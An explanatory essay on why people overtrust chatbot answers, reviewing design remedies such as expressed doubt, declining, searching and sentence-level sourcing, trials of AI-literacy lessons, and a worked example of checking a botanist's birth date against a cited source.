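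Microsoft's design guidance nevertheless includes first-person doubt as a way to reduce overreliance. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that", although the medical trial it cites didn't test percentages. Microsoft also warns that such measures can backfire and says designers should test them with their own users.

When Kim and colleagues asked people why the AI had expressed doubt, 102 of the 186 who had seen it do so thought it had been unable to answer that particular question, for instance because it had found no answer or conflicting ones. This explanation again assumes that the AI looks answers up. Here the assumption led people to the right response, since a failed search is a good reason to look elsewhere. But someone who expects the AI to express doubt when a search fails will have more faith in an invented date that it states without doubt.

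### Changing what the model does

All of these remedies leave some of the checking to the reader. A developer can instead have the model decline to answer, search before answering, or show which sentences are based on a source.

Declining to answer is the most direct way for a chatbot to express doubt. Blanchard and colleagues list explicit statements that there are no data as one of the cues that have changed people's behaviour, but they doubt that an organisation's chatbot would volunteer such statements. Developers choose how readily their models decline, and in late 2026 leading developers were making different choices. In the Artificial Analysis test, Gemini 4 Carbon had a lower error rate than Claude Fable 5.1, mostly because it declined more often.

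Searching before answering probably prevents more errors than any label could. But ChatGPT doesn't search for every answer, and OpenAI's help page advises people to use search or "deep research", a tool that draws on many sources, when accuracy matters. This advice helps people who already suspect that the model's memory will fail, but someone who thinks it is looking up the botanist anyway has no reason to ask for a search. A chatbot would be safer if it searched by default for specific facts about obscure people. This would make answers slower and wouldn't always work, because paywalls and site owners' settings can keep ChatGPT from reading a page, according to OpenAI.

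Marking individual sentences would most directly address the assumption that chatbots look up their answers, because it would show people which parts of an answer came from a page. Anthropic's search tool already attaches quoted text to its claims, and a product could go further by marking every claim without a quotation. These marks needn't clutter the page, since on Xu and colleagues' figures a typical AI Overview would have only one or two. None of the trials described here tested this approach. Leiser and colleagues included direct quotations in one mock-up and underlined uncertain passages in another, but each feature was picked as especially helpful by only one of the nine testers.

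Companies have a commercial reason to hesitate over most of these remedies. In the medical trial, people who saw first-person doubt were less keen to use the system (2.9 out of 5, against 3.3 for those who saw none), and one complained that it was "very non-committal". People who saw search results beside the answers thought less of the model, though the results had made them better at spotting its errors. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting how certain the AI was made people trust its answers less, even when the highlighting also showed where it was confident. These people also spent less time on the answers and clicked less. In Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment, by contrast, people who saw coloured numbers checked more. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such experiments on real users, and that these companies are unlikely to publish the results.

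Hiding doubtful content may avoid this conflict. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI-written biographies in which some details were false. One version highlighted the doubtful details, and another highlighted the sound ones. A third replaced the doubtful details with a mark, and a fourth made them vaguer, changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the AI more when it removed the doubtful details or made them vaguer, and they thought the answers were just as good.

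The extra trust was reasonable in this trial because human fact-checkers had already identified the false details. A real chatbot has to estimate which details are doubtful. It may leave a false statement in an answer that looks as if someone has already corrected it, or replace a useful true detail with a vaguer one. Still, in the botanist's case, "born in the late eighteenth century" would be a better answer than a made-up day in March, and a family historian who wanted the exact date would know that it was still missing.

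## Trials of teaching: can people learn a better picture?

Companies decide how their chatbots behave, but anyone can teach people to use them more carefully. A lesson could help the family historian in at least three ways. It could explain that a model works by predicting one token after another. It could explain when a model is likely to be wrong, so that they distrust an exact birth date for an obscure botanist. Or it could train them to check answers, so that they open the county history society's page before copying anything. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought they understood AI terms well were no more likely to check an answer.

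Checking protects people from false answers, but researchers have seldom measured it. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for training educators in AI comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They instead analysed more than 17,000 messages from conversations with chatbots that 87 educators had built during a course.

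### Lessons on how a model works

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that lets beginners look inside a working language model. A model processes text in layers, and the site shows which words each layer's result is closest to. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model continues with "Rome". The user can then run a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower, drag one of its intermediate results into the Colosseum sentence, and see the answer change to "Paris". This demonstrates that the model computes its answer rather than looking it up in a stored entry on the Colosseum.

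The researchers randomly assigned people with no formal AI background to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a site that shows the parts of a small, older model as it predicts the next word. They analysed results from 61 people, who took a test of 13 multiple-choice questions straight after using their site. Two of the questions directly concern the belief that chatbots look up their answers. One asks whether a chatbot that can't search the web got an answer right by looking it up in an internal database or by generating it from patterns in its training. The other asks why such a chatbot might cite a court case that doesn't exist. The right answer is that it predicted likely text, just as it does when it states something true.

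On average, PatchLens users got 7.4 questions right and Transformer Explainer users got 8.7. Random guessing would get about three right. The comparison was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer right answers for PatchLens users to 0.3 more. The "looked up" question was among the hardest for PatchLens users. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much people learned from either site.

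PatchLens users did experiment more. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. One PatchLens user typed "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday", adapting an exercise that shows the model can draw only on its training and the current prompt.

The "looked up" question is a fair test because it specifies a chatbot without web search. A less careful question names ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and treats as wrong the statement that the model works like a search engine and generates "each answer" from information it pulls from the internet. That statement is wrong about the model, but someone who had just watched Copilot search might well choose it. Lincroft and colleagues recognise the wider problem that people learn about a model on its own and then go back to a product that adds search and other tools.

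The evaluation in *Transformer Explainer* (2024) had a clearer result. Non-experts who used the site understood the concepts better than those who used a blog post or a video, and the differences were statistically significant. This too was a test of understanding right after a single session. It is good evidence that people can learn how a model works, but it does not show whether they then treat its answers differently.

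### Feeling better informed

In a larger trial, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, gave 605 US adults an interactive lesson, the same material as a plain document, or no lesson. Each person was assigned one of four topics. Scores were higher after the interactive lesson on three of the topics, but on the fourth, large language models, they fell in all three groups, including the one with no lesson.

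The researchers suggest that language models are less intuitive than topics such as fairness. This can't explain why people who had no lesson also did worse on the second test, although their decline was small enough to be due to chance. A likelier explanation is that the second test was harder. Before the interactive lesson, people answered questions about a model that summarised scientific papers, and afterwards about a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a brief. These questions covered risks and sensible uses, so they measured whether people knew when a model might be wrong rather than how it worked.

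We can avoid the problem of unequal questions by comparing only the scores after the lesson. The averages were 66% for the interactive lesson, 68% for the document and 63% for no lesson. If the lessons helped, they didn't help much. But people rated their own knowledge of AI higher after taking the interactive lesson on language models (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56) and after reading the document.

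The same caution applies to *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a trial with 274 people in which some played the part of a model going through training. They rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the control group did, conventionally a medium to large effect. The role-play may have made them feel more knowledgeable, but trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because both had read about AI's limitations.

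### Lessons followed by a test of behaviour

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong on four of them. Beforehand, about half spent roughly four minutes reading a text that explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, gave examples of hallucinations, and offered tips for using it well. The others read only a general introduction.

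Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the other group. With so few students, that difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. Students who had read the full text also ignored 37% of the right advice, compared with 19% in the other group, a clearer difference of 0.78 standard deviations.

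With a more accurate chatbot, the lesson would do more harm than good. If ChatGPT had been right nine times in ten and the students had behaved in the same way, the lesson would have led them to reject about 16 more right answers in every hundred and accept about one fewer wrong one. The experiment may exaggerate this harm, though, because ChatGPT's answer disappeared from the options once a student declined the advice. A student who then worked out the same answer couldn't choose it.

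A longer lesson with practice had more encouraging results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered how models generate text and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, everyone worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

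| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in follow-up questions is large (0.80 standard deviations), and the workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils' earlier reports of their attitudes to AI and knowledge of it barely correlated with their final scores (0.01), which is a good reason to be wary of trials that measure only self-reports.

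Clerc and colleagues didn't measure whether pupils checked facts against outside sources. A follow-up question can clarify a vague answer, but it is a poor way to catch an invented one. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT a follow-up question about the invented *Varghese* case, it replied that the case was real.

In one recent trial, cited by Lincroft and colleagues, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave students "inoculation" training, which prepares people in advance to resist misleading material, and found that it made them verify ChatGPT's answers more often. But when Spearing and colleagues tested inoculation among other measures in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, people became more sceptical of AI in general, yet a misleading article still influenced them. A lesson that only makes people distrust AI may therefore have the same weakness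 as a general on-screen warning.

### Learning to leave the page

When professional fact-checkers come across an unfamiliar website, they leave it to find out what other sources say about it, a habit researchers call lateral reading. Genetic Literacy Project's *Social media gullibility* describes lessons in lateral reading that took a total of 150 minutes over a semester of an American government course. Across two semesters, 3,488 students took a test at the start and end of the course, and they became much better at spotting untrustworthy sources. One test item was a website that claimed to be independent of industry but had backing from fossil fuel interests.

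Those students were judging websites, whose owners a reader can look up. The skill needs some adapting for chatbots, because an answer that a chatbot gives from memory has no source to investigate, and the reader has to look up the claim itself. Teachers already have lesson plans for this. The Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* explains how chatbots produce information and gives students practice in checking their claims elsewhere. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson on the same skill. Both plans are sensible, but they aren't evidence that the lessons work. Students also need to know that when they leave the chatbot to check a claim, the first thing they see may be an AI summary.

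It isn't clear how long any of these effects last. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing people, and most of the other researchers tested them immediately. Rani et al. (2026), in *Althea*, summarise older research that didn't involve chatbots. It found that resistance to manipulation can last for weeks after inoculation, while improvements in judging sources fade unless people keep practising. A single workshop at the start of a school year is therefore unlikely to be enough.

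Even people who know the risks can get tired of checking a chatbot's answers. *Conversations over Clicks* (Kim, Kosakovsky Pond and MacNeil, 2025) describes how one of the three, a researcher with plenty of AI experience, used a chatbot without web search to learn an unfamiliar topic in biology. The researcher sent 92 messages, got replies averaging about 208 words, and tried to verify much of what they contained. The resulting "verification fatigue" pulled attention away from the task. This is one person's experience with an older model, but it suggests that people who use chatbots a lot won't keep following advice to check everything.

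### Autocomplete, a blurry JPEG, a wordsmith or an acquaintance

Most people will never take a course on language models, so a short comparison may be all the teaching they get. The most common comparison is to autocomplete. In 2023 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to "a blurry JPEG" of the web, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. He described a photocopier that compressed a floor plan and labelled three rooms of different sizes with the same area. The labels were sharp, so nothing showed that two of them were wrong.

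Librarians offer their own pictures of what a chatbot is. In *What is hallucination (in models like ChatGPT)?*, a help page from Baylor University's library, Filgo explains that these models were never designed to be search engines and might be thought of as "wordsmiths". Another common suggestion is to treat a chatbot as a well-read but fallible acquaintance.

| Comparison | What it predicts correctly | Where it misleads about a chatbot that can search |
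|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | True and false sentences come from the same process | It implies that no answer draws on a source, so people may dismiss one that does |
| Blurry JPEG | Rare facts suffer more than common ones, and plausible detail fills the gaps | It implies that the chatbot has nothing newer or sharper than its training text |
| Wordsmith | The chatbot is good at summarising and redrafting | It implies that the chatbot is no use for facts, though answers based on a search are usually right |
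| Well-read acquaintance | The answer is usually right, but it is worth asking for a source when it matters | People often hesitate when unsure and remember where they read something, but a chatbot may do neither |

The first three comparisons describe a model that answers without searching the web, so Filgo's page, last updated in June 2024, adds a separate tip that models "grounded" in web results hallucinate less and link to their sources. That tip is more useful today than the comparison it qualifies.

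Of the four descriptions, the acquaintance holds up best, provided people understand that this acquaintance sometimes reads from a page and sometimes speaks from memory, in the same tone of voice. They can then ask whether each answer came from a page or from memory. Chen and colleagues found that trust was lowest after their video presenting LLMs as companions, so comparing a chatbot to a person may not make people too trusting. However, they didn't test an acquaintance, and none of the trials described here compared the four descriptions to see which leads people to accept the fewest errors.

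### Checking one answer

Suppose the family historian asks a chatbot about the botanist, and it replies, "The botanist was born on 14 March 1771", with a link to the county history society.

The historian should first work out whether the date came from a retrieved page or from the model's parameters. A link beside the sentence suggests a retrieved page. Without a link, the date may be a guess, and the historian should either ask the chatbot to search or look it up in a search engine.

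Once the chatbot has given a link, the next step is to open it. The page might not load, or it might be about someone or something else with the same name. Even a real, reputable source may have little to do with the question. When chemistry students checked references that AI had given them, only 58% of those they could confirm were real were relevant to their essays, according to the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It*.

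Then the historian needs to find the sentence that supports the date. Searching the page for "1771" takes a few seconds. Suppose the search finds "baptised 14 March 1771". The chatbot found the right person, page and date, but it reported a baptism as a birth. Parish registers of that period usually recorded baptisms, which could take place days or years after the birth. Someone who only glanced at the page would see the date and think it confirmed the answer.

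How much further to go depends on what a mistake would cost. Checking is worth the effort when

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

If an answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong and checking takes two minutes, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 20 minutes. If the check would catch only half of the errors, the threshold rises to 40 minutes. Rough guesses at these numbers are enough to decide whether to check in most cases. The chatbot's answer will do for a birthday in a pub quiz, where a mistake only loses a point. But a dose of medicine needs checking against the leaflet or with a pharmacist, even if the chatbot is very likely to be right, because a wrong dose could kill someone.

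A published family tree falls in between. Other people will copy the date, and correcting their copies later could take many hours. A genealogy site that gives the same date is little help if it took it from the history society. Asking the county archive for a copy of the register entry would be better. If the entry records only the baptism, the tree should give "baptised 14 March 1771" and leave the date of birth blank.
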